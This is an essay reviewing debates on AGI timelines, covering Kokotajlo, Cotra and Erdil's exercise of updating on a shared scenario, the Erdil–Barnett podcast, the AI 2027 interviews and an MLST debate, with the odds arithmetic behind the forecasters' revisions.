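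The test mattered to Erdil because poor transfer was one of his main reasons for thinking that AI would not greatly speed up the economy or its own development. Cotra also leaned slightly against seeing such transfer within a decade, but she did not think AI needed it to automate AI research. She compared the systems she expected to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. Training AI specifically to code could give it similar instincts for coding. She thought weak transfer would still leave awkward gaps that took larger models or more work to fill, so seeing strong transfer would make her timelines about as short as Kokotajlo's.

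Kokotajlo expected the same kind of specialist AI, but thought it would speed up research enormously despite the gaps. Habryka's introduction lists better transfer as something that would shorten all three timelines, but according to the approved summary, Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux. Both can be true, since better transfer could slightly shorten his four-year median without changing his mind about anything important.

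A successful demonstration would shrink the gap between the longest and shortest forecasts from 36 years to about 9 if Erdil moved to Cotra's 13 years and Cotra to Kokotajlo's 4. A failure would do far less to resolve the disagreement, because neither Cotra nor Kokotajlo thought AI needed this ability to transform the world. To find observations that would matter to all three, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario leading to AGI in 2026, and they ended the dialogue by estimating how each stage would change their forecasts.

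## The exercise in updating on a shared scenario

Kokotajlo's scenario had six stages and ran from early 2024 to late 2026. He asked Cotra and Erdil to suppose that each stage happened as written, and to give the probability they would then assign to AGI arriving by 2027. All three would be judging the same imagined evidence, so their answers could show whether they disagreed about what it meant or had just started with different estimates.

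In Habryka's dialogue, when Kokotajlo first offered to write such a scenario, Cotra predicted fairly accurately that she would find it plausible but give it a probability two to five times lower than his.

### From a better chatbot to superintelligence

In stage 1, a company releases a bigger and better model than GPT-4. It can respond to a screenshot with keystrokes and mouse clicks, and it has some new but unreliable abilities. In stage 2, the company trains it as an agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself. People leave it running in the background to write and fact-check documents or to write and debug code. The agent causes as much excitement as ChatGPT did. In stage 3, a still bigger model can play board games and some video games decently on the first try.

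Kokotajlo thought things would get serious at Stage 4. The model keeps learning from the tasks its customers give it, and the number of things it can do reliably grows every month without levelling off. Many millions of people treat it as a coworker and trust it with their passwords. Some say that researchers at the leading AI companies have become about twice as productive, because they mostly supervise the AI's work. There are rumors that the next version will stay inside the company.

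In stage 5 the next version does come out, but it refuses to help the public with AI research. Leaks show it is doing a great deal of that research for its developer. It is "basically doing all the work by itself", while the humans watch the results improve, make suggestions and try to understand its experiments. In stage 6, superintelligent AGI exists "by whatever definition is your favorite".

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario as a thought experiment, to find out which evidence would change people's minds. About a year later, someone reviewing the dialogue thought he looked somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but wasn't sure whether he had meant the scenario as his main expectation. Kokotajlo replied that it was "NOT my median prediction" and apologized for not having made that clear. His median for AGI was 2027, about a year later than in the scenario, so events could run a year behind the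 scenario and still match his forecast.

These were the three participants' probabilities of AGI by 2027 after each stage:

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
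| 5 | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row reflects their earlier arguments about compute, reliability and transfer learning.

### The same numbers as odds

By stage 4, Cotra's estimate has risen by 55 percentage points, Kokotajlo's by 40 and Erdil's by 24. The same evidence moves an estimate by more points when it starts near 50% than when it starts near zero, so Erdil's smaller rise is poor evidence that he is less willing to be persuaded.

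Odds avoid the problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. According to Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on where a person started. Here the factor is how many times more likely the events of a stage would be in a world where AGI arrives by 2027 than in a world where it doesn't. These are the factors that the table implies:

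| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Stage 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Stage 0 to 4 in total | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

Over the first four stages, the three participants interpreted the evidence in much the same way. If Erdil had started at Kokotajlo's 50% and applied his own factor of about 7, he would have reached 87% by stage 4, close to Kokotajlo's 90%. If he had started at his own 6% and applied Kokotajlo's factor of 9, he would have reached about 36% instead of 30%. So nearly all of the 60-point gap between them at stage 4 comes from their different starting probabilities.

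The differences between 7, 9 and 12 are too small to mean much. If Erdil had started at 5% or 7% instead of 6%, his factor would have been about 8 or 6. There is also reason to be cautious about the similarity, because the answers weren't independent. Kokotajlo posted his numbers with the scenario, so the others could see them before answering. Erdil's first three factors are almost identical to Kokotajlo's, which may mean that they agreed or that Erdil followed Kokotajlo's pattern. The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by collecting private forecasts first.

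Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil changed his estimate at stage 1, presumably because both already expected someone to release a better model than GPT-4. Cotra's estimate rose at every stage. She found the whole scenario plausible and was mainly unsure whether each step would take more computing power, or more tedious practical work, than Kokotajlo had assumed.

Stage 3 raised Erdil's odds by a factor of only 1.3, even though he had just said that an AI quickly learning an unfamiliar kind of video game would change his mind. Kokotajlo hadn't specified what the model had trained on, and Cotra pointed out that this should matter a lot to someone with Erdil's views. The answer was that the games would probably resemble ones the model had already seen, and so would be little evidence of transfer.

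Two people can also agree about the evidence and still end up further apart in percentage points. Over the first four stages, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grew from 44 points to 60, even though both would be updating towards AGI by 2027 at a similar rate. The gap between Kokotajlo and Cotra fell from 30 points to 15 over the same stages.

### What "all the work" meant at stage 5

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised the others. On a logarithmic scale, stage 5 moved his estimate twice as far as the first four stages combined. He had expected AGI to take decades, so one might think the remaining work would still take about a decade, even with AI speeding up research.

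He answered that he had read "doing all the work by itself" as covering everything involved in running an AI company. He found it hard to imagine an AI that could do this without being AGI, so for him stage 5 described a world where AGI had almost certainly arrived. Cotra had read the phrase more narrowly, to mean that the AI did the research and engineering while humans managed it, much as managers at a technology company direct their staff. She did not think it obvious that such an AI could do everything else.

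Erdil said that on the narrower reading he would be far below 95%. He did not expect AI that could automate AI research but couldn't do the other jobs in an AI company. If such AI appeared, he might raise his stage 4 estimate only slightly, or not at all. His odds could therefore increase by a factor of 44 or stay the same, depending on how he read the same sentence.

In the table, the three seem to finally agree at stage 5, at 95%, 87% and 95%, but the ambiguous wording hid a real disagreement about whether AI that automates AI research would soon lead to AI that can do everything else. With the narrower reading, Erdil would be not far above 30%, still roughly 50 points or more below the other two. They discovered the disagreement only because somebody asked Erdil about a number that looked odd.

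The term "AGI" was also ambiguous, and Erdil said that his answer on the narrower reading would depend on how it was defined. Earlier in the dialogue, he had predicted that the term would become less meaningful as AI passed some of the usual tests and failed others. For example, an AI might pass for human in casual conversation but be unable to do an ordinary job. Cotra disliked the term for a similar reason, but thought the ambiguity would matter less in practice because AI would meet all the plausible definitions within a few years of each other. A difference of a few years could still change the answer to a question about 2027.

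### What the exercise could not settle

Erdil warned that the stages were so vague that it would be hard to decide later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, but still thought the exercise worthwhile. He had written the scenario in a hurry and wanted suggestions for making it more precise. He hoped it would focus the discussion on the parts that would change people's minds most, and that they could compare it with events over the next three years.

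Erdil's warning turned out to be right. In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that AI was roughly at stage 4, although it did not yet learn continually from its users, which stage 4 required. Erdil could no longer remember how he had interpreted stage 4 when he gave his 30%, and concluded that he must have been imagining something more impressive than what had happened. That may well be true, but it is also what Kahneman would expect someone to say after an unwelcome result. Nobody can check Erdil's explanation because he didn't write down his interpretation in 2023.

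Each stage combines several claims that can come true separately. Stage 4, for example, includes continual learning, millions of users who trust the AI with their passwords, and a doubling of researchers' productivity. A forecaster can give a probability for the whole stage without saying which claim matters most. If only some of the claims come true, the forecast doesn't show how far the estimate should move.

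The participants also never said how likely they thought each stage was. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did give such probabilities for its questions, which let the organizers calculate how much an answer was worth. For the scenario, the table only gives upper limits on these probabilities, by the same rule that limited how far the skeptics in that project could expect to move. To be consistent, Erdil could give at most a 20% chance that events would follow the scenario through stage 4 (6% divided by 30%), Cotra at most 27% and Kokotajlo at most 56%.

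Without those probabilities, we can't tell how much anyone's estimate should fall if events don't match the scenario. Suppose all three had given a 10% chance that events would match it through stage 4. If they didn't, Kokotajlo's estimate should drop from 50% to about 46%, Cotra's from 20% to 14% and Erdil's from 6% to 3%. Kokotajlo would hardly have to change his mind, since AGI could arrive by 2027 in many other ways.

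The exercise therefore did much more to identify evidence for short timelines than against them. Erdil had described a slower world earlier in the dialogue, but nobody divided it into stages and asked Kokotajlo how his estimate would change at each one. Habryka noticed this imbalance and ended by proposing a version in which several participants would each write a concrete sequence of events, and the others would forecast how they would respond to it.

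### Running the exercise again

Kokotajlo and others later ran versions of the exercise several times. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes one that closely resembles Habryka's proposal. Each participant wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to artificial superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. They asked each other what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw someone else's scenario come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances of humans losing power to AI and of a good future.

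Asking for a median was better than asking about a fixed year. In the 2023 exercise, Erdil could have cut his expected wait from 40 years to 10 and still given a low probability to AGI by 2027, so the table might barely have shown a large change in his view.

Twenty-three people filled in a feedback form, and nearly all said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and Kokotajlo reported the same from his own experience. Writing out their median scenario helped people most, so later versions of the workshop mostly focused on that. Eli Lifland, one of the organizers, thought the workshop's main benefit was getting people to do something they already wanted to do. Because the participants were willing, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the exercise would help someone who doubts that scenarios are useful at all.

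A student AI safety group went further and dropped the step where people gave probabilities based on each other's scenarios. Its organizers thought this improved the exercise. They added forecasts of AI scores on seven tests, which would have clear answers by the end of January 2025. Afterwards, they thought three tests would have been enough for the time available.

People's preference for the writing is understandable, because someone who has to say what happens in each year may discover that two of their beliefs conflict or that a question they had ignored is important. But the students dropped the step that compared how different people would respond to the same events. Without it, the exercise helps people work out their own views but does much less to explain why they disagree with others. The reviewer who had asked about Kokotajlo's scenario thought that prototyping the format might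 be the dialogue's most important effect, but wasn't sure how much the reruns had changed anyone's mind.

Writing a median scenario is also hard. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcast host Filan that choosing the most likely event at every step can produce a story that is too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67%. Adding one makes the story more realistic as a whole, but the particular event the writer picks will probably not happen, and critics can point to it.

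Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. They set it at roughly Kokotajlo's median dates at the time. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the dates largely stayed the same while Kokotajlo's median moved later. The team wanted to give other people something definite to disagree with. Readers could say which events they thought would or wouldn't happen, much as Cotra and Erdil had done with the six stages.

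## The 2025 Epoch podcast debate between Erdil and Barnett

Erdil returned to these questions in early 2025 in a conversation with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI. In the group's internal forecasting exercises, Barnett's timelines were usually among the shortest, while Erdil's were the longest. They talked for about four hours without a moderator, and Epoch released the recording on 28 March 2025 as a podcast episode titled *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away* (Grilo, 2025). The title was slightly misleading, since neither of them expected AGI in three years. Barnett considered himself more cautious than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was talking about AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027.

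### How far apart they were

Erdil and Barnett compared their estimates of when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. It was then growing by 2% to 2.5% a year. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For AI that could do any remote job, Erdil said 30 years, down from the 40 he had given in Habryka's dialogue.

Barnett's median estimate for growth of 30% a year was later, at 20 years or slightly more. He expected AI to have the necessary abilities in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. But he was only 70% to 80% sure that such growth would follow, even if AI matched humans at everything and needed about as much computing power as a human brain.

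That doubt makes the median date for 30% growth much later. If growth has a 75% chance of following the capability, the probability of growth reaches 50% only when the probability of the capability reaches 67%. Suppose the chance that the capability still hasn't arrived halves every 12.5 years. The probability of the capability then reaches 50% after 12.5 years but takes almost 20 to reach 67%, so the median for growth is almost 20 years away even if growth follows at once. Someone who asked Barnett only about 30% growth would therefore have thought him much more skeptical about AI than he was.

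Although Erdil's median forecast was far off, he gave a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, or 20% to 25% if compute-based models were basically right. Barnett's figure was higher. Both thought the chance in any given year was highest in the near future, because compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for more than about ten years.

### Brilliant at mathematics, bad at Pokémon

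Erdil and Barnett both accepted that AI had gone from hopeless to excellent at mathematics and competitive programming in about five years. They disagreed about what this meant for other work. Erdil thought most jobs depended on agency, meaning the ability to make a plan, carry it out and adapt it when circumstances change. He saw far less improvement in that ability.

One of his examples was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude's training had included so many walkthroughs that it could have advised a human player who was stuck, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave. When something unexpected happened in such games, models often wrote that the game was broken. Barnett had seen similar failures in Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. It kept going in circles on web pages, even though a chatbot could probably have explained how to navigate them.

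Erdil didn't think the length of the tasks was the whole problem. He described some short puzzles by Colin Fraser, who explores the limitations of language models. In one, a model has to find a password in a series of numbered files, and each command costs $1. The model is told that only one file contains the password, and that if a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that one were empty, they all would be. In another puzzle, the password is worth $3 and is in one of ten files, chosen at random. Finding it costs about $5 on average, so the best choice is not to look. Even reasoning models opened files at random in the first puzzle, and models usually lost money in the second.

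Barnett expected AI to overcome this kind of failure within a few years because he had seen it master so many tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, AI had gone from little better than guessing to beating the human experts in about a year. Erdil thought the same history showed models solving old puzzles and then failing at new ones that a person would find no harder, so the number solved didn't indicate how many were left.

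Barnett also estimated a timeline by counting the broad areas of ability AI had yet to master. By his count, AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four areas remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that the first three had taken about nine tenfold increases in compute, and that the rest of the decade would bring only a little more than three. He thought that might be enough for one more area, but doubted it would be agency. Barnett called this "a very good point" but did not give a later date.

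Erdil suspected that AI still lacked more than three or four abilities, partly because it had affected the economy so little. Barnett suggested that AI might need all the abilities together before it had an explosive effect, and Erdil agreed that one couldn't simply extrapolate from its impact so far. But if AI does need them all together, its small impact is weak evidence about how many are still missing.

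### Moravec's paradox

Erdil used Moravec's paradox to explain why ordinary abilities might be the hardest for AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts had come up in the 2023 dialogue, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He thought this was because animals had been evolving those skills for a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

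Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, proposed a more precise version of the paradox. An ability should be hard to replicate in AI if it is both old and very important for survival and reproduction. Evolution can't have stored the skills in our genes, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain perhaps 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution could only improve the brain's design and the way it learns. Erdil thinks this gives humans better algorithms than AI for some tasks, even though leading AI systems train on far more data and at least as much compute.

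He also suggested a way to recognize these tasks. People should differ little at anything evolution has heavily optimized, whereas they differ widely at chess. In the podcast, Erdil estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times as much compute, counting software improvements, to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. He concluded that evolution had never optimized people for chess, which left room for some to be vastly better than others. Barnett gave assembling IKEA furniture as an example of a task where people's abilities differ little. It looks easy because most people can do it, but by this argument it should be hard for a machine.

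Erdil recommends in his essay comparing people with equal training, but the chess comparison uses a world champion who has practiced far more than a club player, which must account for part of the gap. The argument also fits physical skills better than agency. Erdil describes senior management as a new skill at which people vary enormously and predicts that AI will take over substantial parts of it relatively early, yet management involves a lot of planning. Perhaps the old and difficult part is the common sense needed to carry out a simple plan, but Erdil offered no measurement of how much people differ in that.

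*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If they ignore those, the remaining tasks will seem to show that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough in 2012 and 2013.

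This objection is weaker against Erdil's version, which depends on how much people differ at a task and which he described as one signal among many. But he had not tested his version either. Even if it is right, it only suggests which abilities AI will acquire later, not how much later, so it can't explain why a forecast should be 35 years instead of 10.

### Missing data and transfer learning

Erdil's idea of what existing models were missing suggests that the wait for AGI could be short. He asked Barnett to imagine someone from the future handing over a trillion tokens, or word fragments, showing AI models making plans and carrying out work. He thought it more than 80% likely that such data could easily be enough to fix the problem with existing models. But nobody had the data, and he found it very hard to say how much it would cost to produce.

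Barnett suggested recording people at work and training a model on the recordings. The model might then succeed at some tasks, and developers could have it attempt many more and train it on the successful attempts. Erdil wondered whether recordings would have been enough to teach models mathematics, but he considered Barnett's approach the most promising he knew of. Neither estimated how many years the approach would take, although their estimates might have explained much of the gap between their forecasts.

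The amount of data required depends on transfer learning, which Barnett considered a major crux. If general training carries over well to new kinds of work, developers need far fewer examples. Erdil saw signs that it didn't. He thought reasoning models were best at combining existing knowledge. One had recently solved a difficult problem set by the mathematician Daniel Litt, largely by drawing on obscure results that few humans would know. That ability hadn't made such models good at handling surprises in a video game.

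Barnett agreed with Erdil's examples but still expected developers to fix these faults. Before large language models, he would not have expected AI to hold complex conversations on subjects unlike anything in its training data. He had underestimated transfer learning before, so he was now more optimistic about it. He admitted that he was relying heavily on intuition.

As in 2023, Erdil wanted evidence involving video games. If models suddenly became competent at Pokémon games for which they had no walkthroughs, he would shorten his timelines by more than he had when AI companies' revenue grew faster than he expected.

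### Should Erdil "update all the way"?

Erdil's timelines had been getting shorter, and Barnett asked whether anything in the previous three years had made them significantly longer. If every revision went in the same direction, he said, maybe Erdil should "just update all the way" and adopt Barnett's timelines, or even Kokotajlo's. Barnett himself had written in *Updating my AI timelines* that people had come to see him as "a long AI timelines guy" after he offered to bet against short timelines, but that he had since changed his views substantially.

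Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have expected 30% growth to be 200 years away. Barnett said he would once have guessed the late 21st century. They thought they had perhaps started from different expectations and responded to the evidence in the same way. Later, Erdil said that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger and less impressive than he had expected, but that it had not affected his views much.

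Barnett's challenge relies on the same rule that limited how far the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration could expect to move. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average probability they expect to hold later, but upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally likely.

For example, suppose someone thinks the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every ten years, so they give a 50% chance that it will arrive within the next ten. There is a 93% chance that it won't arrive in the first year, in which case their probability for the same deadline falls to 46%. In the other 7% of cases, AGI arrives and the probability becomes 100%. Weighted by likelihood, the average is still 50%. This person can therefore be 93% sure, without making a mistake, that their next revision will be towards later dates.

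Expecting to revise a forecast in one direction is an error unless a less likely but larger revision in the other direction balances it. In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith discusses people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. This could be reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but otherwise they should already have been worried. Similarly, Erdil told Barnett that AI would probably make another advance as big as the one in mathematical reasoning before the end of the decade, so such an advance shouldn't shorten his timelines much unless it comes unusually early or is in agency.

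A short run of revisions in one direction proves little. Even if revisions towards shorter and longer timelines are equally likely, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16. "Update all the way" also has no clear stopping point. Barnett's own guess for when growth would reach 30% had moved from the late 21st century to about 20 years away, so by the same reasoning he should have shortened it further.

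In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the time of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's timelines had shortened slightly.

Neither Erdil nor Barnett changed an estimate during the conversation. But *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published less than a month after the episode, gave a median of about 20 years for the automation of remote work, ten years less than Erdil had told Barnett. This looks like the pattern Barnett had complained about, though a change of method may explain it.

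In the podcast, Erdil had said that he lacked a clear trend to extrapolate. In the essay, he extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and estimated that automating all remote work would correspond to revenue of about $20 trillion a year. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it grew by the same number of dollars every year, it would take centuries. Erdil thought a path between the two was most plausible. He did not mention the conversation with Barnett, so it is unclear whether that conversation influenced him.

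### What they agreed on

Erdil and Barnett spent well over half of the four-hour podcast on views they shared and on why they thought other people were wrong. They thought many people with short timelines misunderstood how AI would transform the economy. They expected most of the growth to come from AI doing ordinary work everywhere, rather than from the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Amodei had described.

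Erdil argued that adding more brilliant researchers soon brings diminishing returns, because researchers also need experiments and data. He cited the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers. Even if that was true, he said, ten Napoleons in one army would not have been worth 400,000.

Erdil and Barnett made the economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimated that public and private R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half came from investment in capital, such as more and better equipment. They also reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. They argued that by the time AI could do a researcher's whole job, it would already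 have automated many jobs that are more routine.

This affects timelines because many forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that AI will first automate AI research, which will speed up everything else. Erdil and Barnett thought research would run short of computing power for experiments. In their view, even a hundred times as many researchers in 2010 would have struggled to foresee the success of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they couldn't yet test such ideas at a large enough scale.

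They were just as critical of economists who expected little from AI. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu had estimated that it would raise economic output by about 0.5% or 0.6% over ten years. Erdil's median estimate was 5% by 2030. He thought Acemoglu's main mistake was to assume that AI would improve only slightly in ten years. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly criticizes Frey and Osborne's 2013 prediction that computerization would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, which later kinds of AI did not require.

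Erdil and Barnett shared so much that they could skip arguing about whether AI would ever transform the economy. Barnett thought they had the same underlying model with different parameters. Erdil suggested that one of these parameters was the number of major discoveries still to come. He also suggested that he had expected slower change since before he learned anything about AI. Two people with different models would probably not have reached such a specific account of their disagreement.

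But the people they criticized weren't there to answer. For example, Erdil and Barnett found it suspicious that people who expect AI to kill everyone give so many different arguments for that conclusion. An opponent could have replied that several independent arguments normally make a conclusion more likely.

Nobody in the debate defended the idea that AI would automate AI research early, either. Barnett, who had the shorter timelines, might have been expected to, but like Erdil, he didn't believe it. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to Erdil and Barnett's article, gives several reasons why it might happen. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first AI workers were expensive to run. AI companies understand this work well and can use their own records of it as training data. Research also tolerates mistakes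 better than surgery does, because the quality of the best ideas matters most. If AI did automate this research early, it might speed up its own development while still often failing at ordinary tasks, and Erdil's evidence about agency would count for less.

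## Podcast debates between opposing camps

Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who did expect AI to automate AI research early, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, six days after Epoch released Erdil and Barnett's conversation. That same day, they spent three hours on the Dwarkesh Podcast defending it against the host, Dwarkesh Patel. Two weeks later, Erdil appeared on the show with Tamay Besiroglu, who had also worked at Epoch, in an episode called *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025).

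The two pairs never spoke to each other. Patel raised his own doubts with Alexander and Kokotajlo, then put several of their arguments to Erdil and Besiroglu. He disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, the start-up they had founded to automate all work, but he still argued against them.

### Faster research or a broader economy

Alexander told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the scenario has AGI arriving in 2027 and possibly superintelligence in 2028. In it, AI first automates coding, then automates the whole research process, and finally does research better than any human. For each stage, the team estimated how much work was left and how much the previous stage would speed it up.

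Kokotajlo guessed that superhuman coders would make algorithms improve five times as fast. Overall AI progress would be only about 2.5 times as fast, because computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Those figures imply that algorithms account for a little under 40% of progress. He guessed that fully automating research would make algorithms improve 25 times as fast, which by the same arithmetic would make overall progress about ten times as fast.

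Alexander suggested thinking of their timelines as running to 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress happening in 2027 and 2028. At a tenfold speed-up, that progress would still take five to seven years. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the last stage, for which Kokotajlo guessed offhand a speed-up of hundreds of times, or perhaps a thousand.

Erdil told Patel that he expected AI able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu would shorten that timeline by about five years, or 20%. Alexander expected AGI 18 years earlier than Erdil did, but may have thought there was more ordinary work left to do. He was illustrating a point rather than giving a forecast, but his illustration suggests that the two pairs disagreed mainly about the speed-up.

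Besiroglu thought the term "intelligence explosion" was about as unhelpful as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Like Erdil and Barnett, he expected growth to come from using AI across the whole economy.

Patel had already pressed Alexander and Kokotajlo on whether more researchers would help. Friends at the AI companies had told him that only 20 or 30 people worked on the core training methods. If headcount were the bottleneck, he thought, OpenAI would be hiring every mathematics PhD from Harvard. Kokotajlo accepted most of this. The model already included steeply diminishing returns from adding researchers. Its speed-up came from AI that thought 20 to 90 times as fast as people and had better "research taste", meaning judgment about which experiments to run. By mid-2027 in the scenario,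 only taste and computing power still limited progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought computing power would become the limit much sooner. Besiroglu pointed out that ordinary software had become about 30% more efficient each year, roughly in step with hardware, and that AI algorithms had started improving faster when spending on chips rose sharply. Many of the big advances, including the transformer, were ways to use more chips. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with less computing power. Erdil answered that a badly run laboratory can waste its chips, but that this doesn't show a well-run one could do without them.

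The two pairs came closest to a direct argument over a survey Kokotajlo had done. According to Patel, Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much they would get done with a thirtieth of their computing power, and they had answered about a third as much as usual. This matters because AIs doing the same research, thinking 30 times as fast but sharing the same chips, would have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. If they got a third as much done per hour, they would still make ten times as much progress overall.

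Erdil replied that the researchers had imagined only themselves losing chips, so they would still benefit from discoveries by colleagues and rivals who had plenty. He argued that the experiment that mattered was one in which the whole industry had 30 times less computing power, and nobody had ever run it. This is a strong objection, and Kokotajlo wasn't there to answer it. He also couldn't correct Patel, who went on to describe the result as losing a third of one's progress with a tenth of the computing power, which greatly understated the loss.

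Besiroglu conceded that if AGI did arrive in 2027, the probability of an explosion driven by software alone was "quite high", because computing power would not have grown enough by then to explain AGI any other way.

### The same question to both pairs

Patel asked both pairs why AI models, trained on almost everything written, had not made discoveries by connecting facts from different fields. He gave the example of a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency and migraines had similar effects in the brain, which led to a treatment.

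Alexander thought people were also bad at noticing connections. English speakers rarely notice that "happy", "perhaps" and "hapless" share a root until somebody points it out. Kokotajlo said models missed such connections because nobody had trained them to look for them. He also complained that people kept declaring the whole language model approach doomed because of limitations that new models overcame within a year or two.

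Erdil thought it was more revealing that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. When Patel said such models had existed for only six months, Besiroglu replied that this was a long time, given how much mathematics they had written.

Kokotajlo's warning has held up better. Wiblin's July 2026 review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, counted an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry among the year's main evidence, and AI has since proved far more famous results. But early success in mathematics fits Moravec's paradox, which Erdil and Besiroglu also relied on. Wiblin found that AI still struggled to run a shop or a café in mid-2026, so the mathematical results don't refute Erdil and Besiroglu's main reason for expecting a long wait.

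The two pairs made similar predictions for the rest of 2025. Kokotajlo thought that by December an agent would be able to organize an office party, though unreliably and with some hilarious mistakes. Erdil thought an agent would be able to book a flight, but he didn't see this as much progress towards automating a job, because nobody's job consists of booking flights.

Besiroglu named results that would change his mind, including an AI finishing an arbitrary new video game it had never read about and OpenAI earning about $500 billion in revenue. He gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion, but that would not have changed his mind much. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026.

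### Kokotajlo, Marcus and Hendrycks

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (June 2025) was a two-hour, in-person debate between Kokotajlo, the cognitive scientist and skeptic Gary Marcus, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has created several widely used AI tests. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. Hendrycks thought there were years, not decades, to prevent a catastrophe.

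Marcus argued that AI had still not solved the basic problems of cognition he had described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. One of them is applying a rule outside the range of the training examples. Marcus had trained a small neural network to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones. It failed on odd numbers because every training example had ended in zero. In 2025 he saw some quantitative improvement but "no principled solution to any of the gaps", and he complained that current AI could not play chess reliably.

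Kokotajlo's forecasting method already allowed for such problems. His group estimated when AI would reach top scores on the available tests, then added time for everything those tests missed. Marcus was in effect arguing that the added time should be much longer than Kokotajlo assumed, and that more computing power might not shorten it. Better test scores could not settle this, especially since Marcus suspected that many test questions had leaked into the training data. He expected progress to require a shift to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

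They agreed more on policy. According to an automated summary of *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, all three thought AGI could bring great abundance and that developers were putting capability ahead of safety. They discussed three limits: no fully automated self-improvement, no release of AI with expert skills in dangerous biology or hacking without strong safeguards, and secure storage for the most capable models. They disagreed about how to enforce these limits. Kokotajlo wanted developers to advance slowly and pause to study each step, Hendrycks preferred deterrence between countries followed by treaties, and Marcus questioned why everyone assumed that development could not be stopped.

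Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who thinks the whole approach is wrong can both support those limits, so the debate is more useful to legislators than to forecasters.

### The least impressive thing AI won't do

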